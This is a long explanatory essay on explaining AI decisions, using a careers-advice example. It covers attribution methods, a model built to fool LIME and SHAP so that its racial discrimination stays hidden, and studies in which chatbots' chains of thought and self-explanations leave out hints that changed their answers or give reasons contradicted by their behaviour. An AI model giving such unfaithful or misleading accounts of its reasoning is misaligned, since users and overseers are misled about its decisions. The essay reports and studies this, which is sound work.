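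|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular, the leading foundation model | No | 1,957 | 2,395 |
| LightGBM, which combines many decision trees | No | 1,411 | 1,515 |
| Explainable Boosting Machine | Yes | 1,254 | 1,150 |
| Linear model | Yes | 988 | 435 |

The Explainable Boosting Machine is closely related to the 2015 pneumonia model. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) reports that it is about as accurate as leading black boxes such as random forests and XGBoost, which also combines decision trees. On this leaderboard it ranks above random forests (rated 1,173) but below XGBoost (1,359). Based on the ratings, LightGBM should beat it on about 71% of datasets, and Kumo-Tabular should beat it on about 98%. So the best black boxes now nearly always beat it on tabular data, where Rudin's claim was strongest.

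However, ratings count only wins, not their margins, which vary widely. *XNNTab* (2025) compares methods on seven tables, using a measure of correct classification that runs from 0 to 1. On one table, logistic regression scored 0.78 and XGBoost 0.82, a difference many advisers would gladly accept to be able to explain the result. On another, the scores were 0.36 and 0.97. *Learning to model pediatric asthma exacerbation from multiple risk factors* (2026) replaced a neural network with a readable formula for predicting children's asthma attacks in coastal Virginia, and the share of the variation that the model accounted for fell by 58%.

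A large loss usually occurs because inputs interact. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) uses bicycle rentals as an example. On working days, rentals peak during the morning and evening commutes, and on days off they peak around midday. A model with one curve for the time of day averages the two patterns and fits neither. Adding charts for pairs of inputs improves accuracy, but then no single chart shows the effect of the time of day. As a compromise, the paper uses two curves, one for working days and one for days off. For the rentals, this recovered 83% of the accuracy gain from the pair charts. In a test with 25 people, participants answered questions more accurately from the curves than from the pair charts.

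A company that wants a readable model has to try several. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 tables of data. Explainable Boosting Machines and a method that searches for short mathematical formulas did best at predicting quantities. When the task was sorting cases into two groups, such as "stayed" and "left", the ranking was not stable, and nothing the researchers measured about a table reliably predicted which method would suit it.

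Some developers make only part of the calculation readable. In *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026) changed the last step of a foundation model so that every prediction is a weighted average of the outcomes of past cases. The modified model did about as well as the opaque originals on 55 datasets. With such a model, Lena's adviser could see which former clients counted most towards her 90, a comparison with past cases similar to the one nH Predict makes for patients. But the opaque part of the network still determines which clients count as similar to Lena, so the adviser wouldn't learn why those clients counted most.

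Rudin's weaker proposal has held up better than the claim that readable models are as accurate as black boxes. The loss of accuracy can be trivial or severe, and only a test on the company's own data will show which. An adviser can ask the company how accurate the best readable model it tried was, and a company that never tried one can't claim that it needed a black box.

Images are harder because a single pixel means nothing, so giving points to each one would explain nothing. A concept bottleneck model must first describe the picture in terms that people understand, such as "irregular border", and then base its prediction on those terms. Experts usually choose the terms beforehand, and may choose ones that the model can't use well. MIT's *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions* (2026) reports a new method by Antonio De Santis and colleagues. According to a summary on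 daily.dev, it extracts concepts that a trained vision model has already learned, has a language model put them into plain words, and limits each prediction to five. In tests on bird species and skin lesions, it was more accurate than earlier concept models but less accurate than black boxes. *SL-CBM* (2026) reports that the concepts in concept bottleneck models often fail to match the right part of the picture, so a model might report an irregular border while responding to something elsewhere on the skin.

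For text, a readable model can count words and give each a weight, which may be enough to sort complaint letters by subject. No readable model can write advice the way large language models do, so anyone who uses a chatbot relies on a black box.

### Three ways to question a tool from outside

Suppose that Lena tries a smaller tool from another company. It asks only three yes-or-no questions: whether she has good science grades (S), whether she has care experience (C) and whether she lives near a training hospital (H). Lena has been volunteering in a care home since she first saw her adviser, so she answers yes to all three. She scores 90 for nursing, and this tool also recommends any occupation that scores 60 or more. The company won't reveal its model but lets the adviser run it with any answers:

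| Questions answered yes | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| S | 30 |
| C | 40 |
| H | 20 |
| S and C | 80 |
| S and H | 30 |
| C and H | 50 |
| S, C and H | 90 |

With so few questions, the adviser can work out the black box's entire rule from eight runs and write it as a readable model. Everyone starts with 20 points. Science grades add 10, care experience adds 20, and having both adds another 30. Living near a hospital adds 10, but only for people with care experience. Forty yes-or-no questions would produce about 1.1 trillion combinations, so engineers use methods that need fewer runs and give shorter answers.

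To produce a **counterfactual explanation**, the software looks for the smallest change to Lena's answers that would have produced a different result. Someone first has to define "smallest", for example as the fewest changed answers. Most programs search by trial and error, so they find a small change but not necessarily the smallest. The search is easy in Lena's case. She would score 50 without science grades and 30 without care experience, so losing either would end the recommendation. Without the nearby hospital, she would still score 80 and keep the recommendation.

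Lena learns that she needed both her grades and her care experience. She doesn't learn that losing the care experience would lower her score by 60 points and losing the grades by only 40, or that the hospital counts at all. This method can be more useful to a client who was not recommended. Someone with care experience alone scores 40 and would score 80 with good science grades, which might be a reason to take an evening course. The Court of Justice accepted that this kind of statement might be enough for CK.

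**Shapley values** come from game theory. Lloyd Shapley devised them in the 1950s to divide a group's earnings fairly among its members. The software starts with a reference person, here someone who answers no to everything and scores 20. It then switches to Lena's answers one at a time and records how much each switch adds to the score. These amounts depend on the order of the switches, so the software averages them over every possible order. In symbols, the share of an input *i* is the average, over all orders, of *v*(*T* and *i*) − *v*(*T*), where *T* is the set of answers switched before *i* and *v* is the score.

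Science grades add 10 points if they come before care experience and 40 if they come after. Each case occurs in three of the six orders, so their share is the average, 25. Care experience adds 20 when it comes first (two orders), 50 after science grades alone, 30 after the hospital alone and 60 when it comes last (two orders), so its share is 40. The hospital adds 10 after care experience and nothing before it, so its share is 5. The shares add up to 70, the gap between the reference person's 20 and Lena's 90.

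Lena learns that her care experience raised her score the most. But if she subtracts the 25 points for science from her 90, she gets 65 and will think the tool would have recommended nursing even without her science grades. She would actually have scored 50. The 25 is the average effect of adding her science grades when her details are added in different orders. In most of those orders, the grades are added to a profile that differs from Lena's in other ways too.

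The shares also depend on the reference person. If the company compares Lena with someone who already has good science grades and scores 30, the shares become 0 for science, 55 for care experience and 5 for the hospital. These shares correctly explain why Lena scores higher than other people with good grades, but a reader who sees only the chart would conclude that science didn't matter. Nobody can lack an input such as age, so the company has to choose a value for the reference person, and no choice is neutral.

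**LIME.** The name stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". The method builds a small readable model that imitates the black box for people like Lena:

1. The software makes many altered copies of her answers.
2. It runs each copy through the tool and records the score.
3. It gives more weight to copies that are closer to her real answers.
4. It fits a formula in which every answer adds a fixed number of points, choosing the points that best reproduce the recorded scores.
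5. It reports those points as the explanation.

If all eight combinations count equally, the best formula is 10 + 25S + 40C + 5H, where each letter is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The points happen to equal the Shapley shares here. But the formula misses every score by 5 or 10 points and gives Lena 80 instead of 90, because a formula that adds fixed points can't include a bonus for having both science grades and care experience. If only Lena's own answers and the three copies with one answer changed count, the best formula is −20 + 40S + 60C + 10H. It is exactly right for those four cases, but it gives −20 to someone who answers no to everything, whose real score is 20.

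The wide version shows Lena roughly what each answer is worth across all kinds of clients, and the narrow version shows what she herself would lose by changing one answer. She can't tell which she has been given unless the company says how it weighted the copies, and neither version mentions the bonus.

An adviser who knows which alternative Lena has in mind can ask the company to apply any of these methods to the difference between the two scores, such as nursing minus teaching. That would answer "Why nursing and not teaching?" more directly than a separate chart for each score.

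### "Because you watched"

Streaming services give a short reason for a recommendation, and it usually explains little. A common type of recommender stores a list of numbers for each viewer and each film, which it learned from what millions of people watched. To score a film for a viewer, it multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results. For example, a viewer with 0.9 and 0.2 and a film with 0.8 and 0.5 get a score of 0.72 + 0.10 = 0.82. Nobody chose what the numbers stand for, though an engineer might guess that the first relates to dark comedy.

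The numbers that represent a viewer reflect everything they have watched. A label such as "because you watched [film]" may simply name a film from their history whose numbers are close to those of the recommendation. The service might well have made the same recommendation if the viewer had never seen that film. The same doubt applies to a careers site that suggests nursing "because you liked biology", until someone removes biology from the input and checks whether the site still suggests nursing.

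### Where feature attribution fails

Shapley values and LIME are both feature attributions, methods that divide a result among the inputs. Applied to the same three answers, they have now produced quite different numbers:

| Question put to the tool | S | C | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much does Lena lose if only this answer changes? | 40 | 60 | 10 |
| Shapley shares, reference person with none of the three | 25 | 40 | 5 |
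| Shapley shares, reference person with good science grades | 0 | 55 | 5 |
| LIME, all combinations counted equally | 25 | 40 | 5 |
| LIME, only the closest copies counted | 40 | 60 | 10 |

Every row is arithmetically correct. With real tools, people often can't see why the methods differ. In 2022 Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and most had met conflicting explanations at work. They tended to settle the conflict by rules of thumb, such as choosing a favourite method. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) tested attribution methods on artificial data and on standard sets of census and credit records, and found that none was best in all conditions. It warns that choosing a method by reputation risks explanations that are "plausible-sounding but inaccurate".

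Attributions can also credit an input that has nothing to do with the outcome. Suppose a questionnaire asks clients to rate, from 1 to 10, their interest in caring for people and in collecting stamps. An interest in stamps has no bearing on nursing, but some clients give everything a high rating. A model can correct for this by subtracting the stamp rating from the caring rating. An attribution will then show that the stamp rating affected the score, which is true of the model but would badly mislead anyone trying to learn what makes a good nurse. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor.

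*Feature salience* (2026) notes that an attribution alone can't distinguish this harmless correction from a model's reliance on an irrelevant clue. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) reports that the problem arises even in simple linear models. It also describes tests from 2024 in which researchers hid Tetris-like shapes in images and checked whether attributions highlighted them. The methods did so inconsistently, and some did worse than software that traces edges and ignores the model.

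A company can also manipulate an explanation. *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, a 2020 paper by Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, shows how (SHAP is the usual software for Shapley values). Both methods run the model on altered copies of a person's data, and many of the copies don't look like real people, for example a 19-year-old with 20 years' work experience. The researchers built a model that recognizes such copies. It discriminated by race when it judged real people but used a harmless input for the copies, so the explanations hid the discrimination. An easier method is to choose a convenient reference person. That choice removed science grades from Lena's chart, and it could remove race or sex too, without anyone reporting a false number.

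Some limits remain even if everybody is honest. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, a 2022 paper by Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, proves several of them. The theorems cover methods in which the shares add up to the gap between the person's score and the reference score, and the shares for the sum of two models equal the sum of their shares. Shapley values meet both conditions. The paper proves that, for models as flexible as neural networks, someone who uses such shares to infer how the model will respond to a change may do no better than guessing.

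For example, suppose a tool scores clients only by the hours a week they can work. The reference person offers 0 hours and scores 50, and Lena offers 20 and scores 60. The shares must add up to the gap, so her hours get 10 points whatever the model does elsewhere. The score might keep rising, to 65 at 25 hours, or it might peak at 15 hours and fall back to 50 by 25. Lena would see "+10 for your hours" in both cases, and couldn't tell whether offering more hours would help or hurt. LIME's points need not add up to the gap, so the theorems don't apply to it in this form, but it has the width problem described above.

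While the theorems concern what a model will do, a newer result from Germany concerns whether it was right. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* examines what follows when an explanation clashes with common sense. Suppose a client scores 50, and LIME reports that better science grades would lower the score, which the adviser finds absurd. The paper proves that even if the adviser is right, it follows only that some of the tool's estimates are wrong for people with similar answers. The client's own score may still be correct.

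Counterfactuals do slightly better. If two nearly identical people get different results for no good reason, the tool must have decided wrongly about somebody with similar answers, but perhaps not about the client. The same holds for Anchors, a method that looks for a few answers that almost guarantee the result for similar people. This is weak evidence, because for almost any person, most models make a mistake about someone similar. The authors grant that it can be a starting point for a challenge.

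They contrast it with predictive multiplicity. If only four of ten equally accurate networks recommend nursing for Lena, either those four or the other six are wrong about what her answers warrant. If the company picked its network from the ten at random, there is at least a 40% chance that it picked one that is wrong about her. No chart of her inputs could have shown this. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* adds that when a person makes the final decision, someone contesting it also needs to know how that person used the recommendation.

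### What the tests can establish

Defenders of outside tests can accept all these results, because most of them are about what people infer from the numbers. The statement "Without your science grades, this tool would have given you 50" is true, and anyone with access can check it by running the tool again. Rudin's argument that an explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere applies only to a formula meant to replace the whole model. A statement about one person and one change can be completely accurate because it covers far less than the whole model.

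Bilodeau and colleagues recommended deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the model repeatedly to test it. If Lena wants to know whether offering 25 hours would help, the company should run the model with 25 hours. Letting clients try different answers, as the German authors propose, also exposes some wrong data. If the tool has recorded that Lena has no care experience, one run with the correct answer shows how the mistake affected her score. Attributions are then useful mainly for suggesting which of 40 answers to change first.

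The tests can find faults too, as Rudin concedes in one case. Researchers discovered that a network for reading chest X-rays was relying on the word "portable", which appeared on images from a particular type of machine. Rudin writes that a readable model, or even an explanation of a black box, would have revealed this. An engineer looking for faults can follow up a misleading chart with another test, but a client usually sees only one chart and has no way to check it. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes mixed evidence on whether charts help the people who receive them.

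The accuracy figures strengthen the defence. If the best readable model were much worse for people like Lena, insisting on it would give her poor advice with a clear explanation. It would then make more sense to use the black box and let her adviser test it, provided the company allows enough runs, including runs that change two answers at once. Changing one answer at a time would never have revealed that most of the value of Lena's grades depended on her also having care experience.

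One of Rudin's objections would still apply even with unlimited runs. Suppose Lena has a bad back, which none of the 40 questions in her original tool covered. With a readable model, her adviser could check whether any input, such as a question about sick leave, already stands in for physical fitness, and see how many points it carries. With a black box, the adviser could learn that the answer about sick leave changes the score, but could not easily tell whether it does so because of health or because of something that goes with it, and so might count the bad back twice or not at all.

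## Asking a chatbot why it gave its advice

Unlike the matching tool, a chatbot can answer Lena's questions. Suppose she tells one about her job in the shop, her biology pass, her volunteering and her bad back, and asks what work might suit her. It suggests nursing. When she asks why, it replies within seconds that she enjoys helping people, that she passed biology and that hospitals have lifting equipment for staff with back trouble. She can easily follow this explanation, dispute any part of it and ask further questions such as "Why not teaching?", but it is much harder to tell whether the explanation is faithful.

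### Where the reasons come from

The software adds Lena's question to the conversation, and the network writes a reply one word at a time, just as it wrote the recommendation. It has no log of reasons to consult. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a model lacks access to the process behind its own answer. That is probably too strong, because the network also processes the earlier conversation while it writes, so some of the activations that led to "nursing" can still influence the explanation. Barez and colleagues call the idea that a model can draw on such information about itself the "privileged access hypothesis". But the network doesn't have to use this information. Its training text surely included many careers guides, and it can write the reasons that a guide would give for anyone like her.

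When someone asks a model for its reasons, the reasons it gives are a self-explanation. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which specialists call a chain of thought. Some chatbots cite web pages or documents, which may support the advice without having influenced it.

### Cited sources

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) counts a citation as faithful only if the answer causally depended on the document. In its example, a model uses what it learned in training to write that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then attaches a document that agrees. The citation is correct but not faithful, because the model would have written the same sentence without the document.

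Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested how easily a model can be made to cite a different passage for the same answer. They gave a small open model five passages for each question and told it to cite one passage per sentence. Then they copied four words of its answer into a passage it had not cited and asked again. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. When they added four words of that answer to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary, even though the article about Ledger was still among the passages.

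Citations moved like this for 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% of the sentences in three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% in a set based on other web pages. Three versions of the model with extra training in finding correct answers did no better overall. All four models are far weaker than current chatbots, so the rates may not apply to those. Even a citation that stays in place may be unfaithful, because the model may still have written the sentence from memory.

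If the chatbot cites a page on nursing vacancies, Lena's adviser should open it to check whether the claim about vacancies is true, though this won't show whether vacancies influenced the suggestion.

### Reasoning written before the answer

A chain of thought is a better candidate for an explanation, because the model writes it before its advice and every word a model writes can affect the words that follow. But it may leave out something that influenced the advice. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) traces this doubt to a 2023 experiment by Turpin and colleagues, who put misleading cues into their questions, such as an answer that an expert supposedly favoured. The cues changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning didn't mention them.

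In 2025 researchers at Anthropic tried something similar on newer models trained to reason at length. They planted six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions. According to Young, when a hint had changed the answer, it appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning 25% of the time and in DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that included it, so length doesn't show that the reasoning is complete.

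Young then ran the same kind of test on 12 open models. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and again with each hint. The hints always pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the hinted answer, and its reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and were only weakly related to model size.

These percentages depend heavily on the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, almost twice its score in 2025. Young suggests that the new hints were blunter, the model may have changed, and the standard for counting a hint as acknowledged was looser. A second way of judging the same cases raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. Applying any of these numbers to the chatbot an adviser uses would be a mistake.

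The differences between hints are more useful. Models acknowledged 79.4% of the hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but only 53.9% of those citing a Stanford professor's opinion and 35.5% of those citing an answer the model had supposedly given in an earlier conversation. Clients often tell a chatbot what they or someone they respect already thinks, which is more like citing the professor than the stolen answer key. If Lena mentions that her aunt, a ward sister, has always said she would make a good nurse, that remark could well influence the chatbot's suggestion without appearing among the reasons it gives.

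Even when the hint appears in the reasoning, it may not reach the user. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched both the reasoning and the final answer for words connected with the hint, in 10,506 cases where a model had followed one:

| Where the hint's words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In the reasoning and the answer | 32.4% |
| Only in the reasoning | 55.4% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
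| In neither | 11.8% |

GPT-OSS-120B, one of OpenAI's open models, had such words in 93% of its reasoning and in none of its 819 answers. The word search is crude because it misses paraphrases and counts words such as "source" and "pattern" that may have nothing to do with the hint. But the gap is so wide that Lena should read the reasoning if her chatbot displays it.

She still can't assume that each step of the reasoning mattered. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) compares how important reasoning steps look with whether they affect the answer. On 100 questions without a cue, 58% of the responses contained at least one step that affected the answer. When the researchers added a cue suggesting an answer, that fell to 15%. The reasoning still appeared to work out the answer, but the answer seems to have usually come mostly from the cue.

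### Predicting a model from its explanation

Planted hints can test only models that fall for them, and newer models do so less often. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 stated that the company had no viable test dedicated to the faithfulness of reasoning. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, proposed one that needs no tricks. If an explanation is faithful, they argue, someone who reads it should become better at predicting what the model will do in a similar case. They tested this in four steps:

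1. A model receives a case, such as a patient's details, and answers a question with two possible answers, such as whether the patient has heart disease. It also explains its answer.
2. The researchers choose a second case that differs from the first in one or two details.
3. Another model, the predictor, sees both cases and the first answer, and predicts how the first model will answer the second case. It predicts once without the explanation and once with it.
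4. The first model answers the second case, and the researchers check both predictions.

They did this for 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, with 7,000 pairs of cases and five predictors. The pairs came in equal numbers from seven sets, three of them medical. The other four covered employees who might leave, people's incomes, customers' responses to a bank's marketing, and dilemmas for self-driving cars. Except in the dilemmas, both cases in a pair came from existing datasets, so the second person was as realistic as the first.

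The researchers call their measure normalized simulatability gain. It is the share of the possible improvement in the predictions that the explanations deliver:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 70% of the time without explanations and 80% with them, they have gained 10 of a possible 30 points, so the gain is 33%. A gain of 100% would mean that explanations made the predictions perfect, and a negative gain would mean that explanations made the predictions worse.

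Every model's explanations made the predictors more accurate, with gains ranging from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen model to 36.5% for one of the Gemma models. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, a gain of 34.7%. This is good evidence that self-explanations are informative. But no model's explanations raised accuracy above about 82%, so even with an explanation the predictors were wrong at least one time in six.

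Some of those errors were unavoidable because the models didn't always give the same answer to the same question. For the largest Qwen model, even a predictor that always picked the model's most common answer could have reached a gain of only 77.8%. The measured gain was 35.6%. A fully faithful explanation would mention that the answer could have been different, but Mayne and colleagues found that the models' explanations almost never did. In a rare exception, GPT-5.2 wrote that it had chosen between two car crashes "arbitrarily". If a random draw led the chatbot to recommend nursing rather than teaching, its explanation to Lena will almost certainly cite biology and leave out the draw.

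### When the explanation points the wrong way

In 5.8% to 15.1% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors predicted the wrong answer after reading the explanation. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading. That description fits their best example, but it may be a little too strong for the others, since some of the predictors might have been wrong without the explanation too.

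Researchers gave GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 a scenario in which a self-driving car's brakes have failed. The car can continue into a barrier and kill the four men inside it, or swerve and kill four women who are crossing on a red signal. The men and the women have the same occupations. Both models chose to continue. Claude Opus 4.5 cited "the principle of not taking active measures to cause direct harm", and GPT-5.2 wrote that keeping to the current course is generally better than swerving into people. The researchers then swapped the sexes, so that the women were in the car and the men were on the crossing. Both models now chose to swerve, which killed the men again and went against the principle they had given for continuing.

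Each model answered each version only once, so this pair can't show that either model generally favours women. But anyone who trusted the explanation would have expected the car to go straight on.

In the income questions, highly misleading explanations were more common when the second person differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in race, sex or age. The researchers conclude that models mostly have trouble describing how they use the relevant facts, rather than hiding a prejudice. The gain also varied by subject. Across all models, it was 42.8% on diabetes but only 6.0% on the car dilemmas, where the explanations of several small models made predictions worse. Careers advice, which mixes facts with values, could fall anywhere in between.

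For the Qwen models, the researchers also compared the explanations written for users with the full chains of thought. The explanations helped the predictors more, though they averaged 135 words against 722 for the chains of thought. This is consistent with Young's finding that reasoning contains influences which the answer leaves out. A short explanation gives the main factors, but a long chain of thought may contain an awkward one that the explanation omits, so an adviser who has both should read both.

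All the predictors were language models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), by Hong and Roth, reports that explanations also helped human participants predict a model's answers and made them more confident. The size of the benefit depended on how the researchers had altered the questions. Nobody has extended the gain measure to free-form advice. The measure works when there are two possible answers, and Lena's chatbot could have suggested hundreds of occupations.

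### Self-knowledge or a good guess

Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, whoever wrote it. To find out, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. They used the three strongest models in each family:

| Family | Gain with the model's own explanation | Gain with another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
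| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Predictors always did better with a model's own explanation than with another model's. For example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a saleswoman would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2's explanation focused on how recently she had joined the company, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's on her low pay for someone of her age and education. When the researchers gave her a longer time in the job and a higher degree, GPT-5.2 changed its answer and Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't, as their explanations implied. All five predictors got each model's new answer right when they read its own explanation and wrong when they read the other model's.

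The researchers see this advantage as evidence that models have information about themselves that an outsider can't work out. The table supports this, but it also shows that the advantage is small. Another model's explanation produced around nine-tenths of the gain, although that model had no information about the first one's workings beyond its answer. Most of what makes a self-explanation useful for prediction seems to be general good sense about the case, which different models largely share.

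Experiments on the models' workings provide more direct evidence. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey reports that Claude models could sometimes tell when researchers had tampered with their activations, and concludes that they have a "limited, functional form of introspective awareness". In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) reply that the models may have detected only that something was odd. They used the wording of the prompt to push four open models towards a concept, without touching the activations, and the models still often reported tampering. They couldn't repeat the original test because outsiders have no access to the model Lindsey used.

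Singh and colleagues count a report as introspection only if it comes from a part of the model that represents the model's own states, and not merely from ordinary processing that happens to give the right result. Lena only needs the reasons to be the real ones, however the chatbot arrives at them. For her purpose, an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, which Singh and colleagues describe, is more encouraging. Plunkett and colleagues trained models to weigh the features of a choice by random amounts, and the models then reported those amounts accurately. Because the amounts were random, the models could not have got them from a careers guide, so they must have learned something about how they themselves chose.

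Other results are discouraging. Anthropic's model described carrying the 1 to add 36 and 59, but it had used a quite different method. Barez and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Song and colleagues in which models estimated the randomness setting for their own word choice no better than they estimated another model's. They conclude that privileged access is possible for some tasks but neither universal nor reliable. On this evidence, Lena should treat the chatbot's reasons as a decent guess about what influenced it, based on slightly better information than an outsider has.

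### "What would have changed your answer?"

Lena could also ask the chatbot for a counterfactual explanation. The chatbot might reply that without biology it would have suggested social work. This is a claim about its behaviour, so researchers can test it.

In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) gave seven models questions about incomes, house prices and heart disease. The questions used so few details that the researchers could run every possible combination and know exactly which changes would reverse each answer. When they asked only for a change that would do so, the models nearly always named one that worked, but it was usually far larger than necessary. When asked what would bring a house above $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 described the largest house the experiment allowed, with 10,000 square feet and four floors, 46% of the time. That answer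 is correct, but the owner couldn't learn from it how close their own house came to $1.5 million.

When the researchers asked for the smallest change instead, the changes the models suggested were often too small. In the income questions, the share of suggested changes that reversed the answer fell from 97% to 36%. Averaged over all models and topics, the models named the exact smallest change 15% of the time. A patient who acted on one of these suggestions might lower their blood pressure by the stated amount and still get the same answer from the model.

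The seven models are old, and later work gives some reason to expect improvement. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten open models to edit film reviews and pairs of sentences just enough to change their own verdict. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues found no clear link between a model's ability and its success, but their task was harder because models had to find the smallest change to a table of numbers that would change the verdict, while a modest edit that worked was enough in the later study.

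Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the models to name their key reasons before making the edit. The edits became smaller and matched the passages people had marked as important, but they changed the verdict less often. So asking a model for careful, well-organized reasons can produce an explanation that looks better to people but describes the model less accurately.

### Judging reasons by their usefulness

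Because faithfulness is so hard to establish, Herrewijnen and colleagues propose also asking whether a self-explanation helps people decide and act well. They would have models supply arguments and leave the decision to a person. For instance, a medical model could list the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis, and the doctor would choose. This approach treats a self-explanation as a justification. Lena can check whether hospitals have lifting equipment and whether it would be enough for her back, and the answers will help her even if the chatbot suggested nursing because of her aunt.

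Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that usefulness can't replace faithfulness, and write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon". The danger is greatest when someone uses the explanation to try to get a different result. If Lena's brother, who hasn't passed biology, reads her reasons and takes a biology evening course so that the chatbot will suggest nursing to him too, his plan relies on biology having been a real cause of the advice she got.

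### Changing the fact that the chatbot named

An adviser can test a named reason without any technical knowledge. If the chatbot told Lena that her biology pass was important, the adviser can:

1. Paste her original message, unchanged, into ten new conversations and count how often nursing is the first suggestion.
2. Replace the biology pass with something equally believable, such as a history pass, and leave every other word alone.
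3. Paste the altered message into ten more new conversations and count again.
4. Compare the two counts.

The conversations must be new because the chatbot's first answer would otherwise influence the later ones, which is why Mayne and colleagues retested every change from a clean start. The adviser should also switch off any memory the chatbot has of past conversations. The test must be repeated because the chatbot's word choice is random. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) points out that comparing single answers is a sound test only for a model that always gives the same answer to the same question.

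Suppose nursing comes first in eight of the ten original conversations. If it comes first in only two of the altered ones, biology very probably matters, because chance alone would produce a gap that wide in only about one in 40 such comparisons. If it comes first in seven, the adviser has found no sign that the chatbot's stated reason made a difference. If it comes first in five, the result is inconclusive, because chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about a third of the time. The adviser would then need more conversations to tell whether biology matters.

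The check can miss a real cause. If either biology or the volunteering is enough for the chatbot to suggest nursing, replacing one at a time will change nothing, and both will look irrelevant. The adviser can catch this by replacing both together. The new fact can also have its own effect. A history pass might lead the chatbot to suggest teaching, so a second replacement fact is worth trying. Herrewijnen and colleagues also warn that trivial changes of wording, even a missing comma, can alter a model's answer. The adviser can measure this by rewording the original message without changing any facts and seeing how much the count moves.

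A bigger gap is that the check covers only the facts someone thinks of changing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married earned more than $50,000 in 1994, and gave her job as a manager as the main reason. When Mayne and colleagues changed her to a Black divorced woman in the same job, the prediction reversed, although the explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status. Changing her job could never have revealed this. Lena's adviser should therefore also change one or two facts that the chatbot didn't name but that ought not to matter, such as her sex, and certainly the remark about her aunt. The adviser should change these one at a time, because the researchers changed race and marital status together and so couldn't tell which had reversed the prediction.

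The counts show how the chatbot tends to respond, on the day of the test, to messages like Lena's. They can't show why she received her particular answer, which may have been due to chance, and the company may have updated the model since then. The test also requires a feature of the advice that can be counted. It's easy to record whether a reply puts nursing first, but two versions of a retirement plan will differ in dozens of ways. An adviser who wants to test a retirement plan has to choose one feature beforehand, such as the share of the money in bonds, and record only that.

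## Looking inside a language model for the cause of an answer

Counting replies tests only the facts that Lena's adviser thinks to change. The company that runs the chatbot can search for causes more directly, because it can record the model's activations. The two main tools for reading activations are currently attribution graphs, which show which concepts inside the model influenced which others on the way to an answer, and natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into English.

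### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They gave it the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it correctly continued with "Austin". The model might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorized the answer from a similar sentence in its training text. The researchers investigated in four steps:

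1. They trained a substitute for part of the model. It imitates what the model's units do, layer by layer, but it uses 30 million "features" in place of the units. Only a small share of the features are active at once, and a feature often stands for one recognizable concept.
2. They labelled features by reading passages of text that activate them. A feature that responds to passages about Texas gets the label "Texas".
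3. They calculated how much each active feature raised or lowered the others and the final word. Then they removed the weak connections and grouped features with related meanings, which left a readable map, the attribution graph.
4. They tested the map on the original model, by changing a group of features and checking whether the answer changed as the map predicted. They had fixed the labels and groups beforehand, so they couldn't adjust them to fit the result.

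In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". Suppressing the Dallas features made the model name the capitals of other states. Suppressing the features that prepare it to name a capital made it give a word that wasn't a capital.

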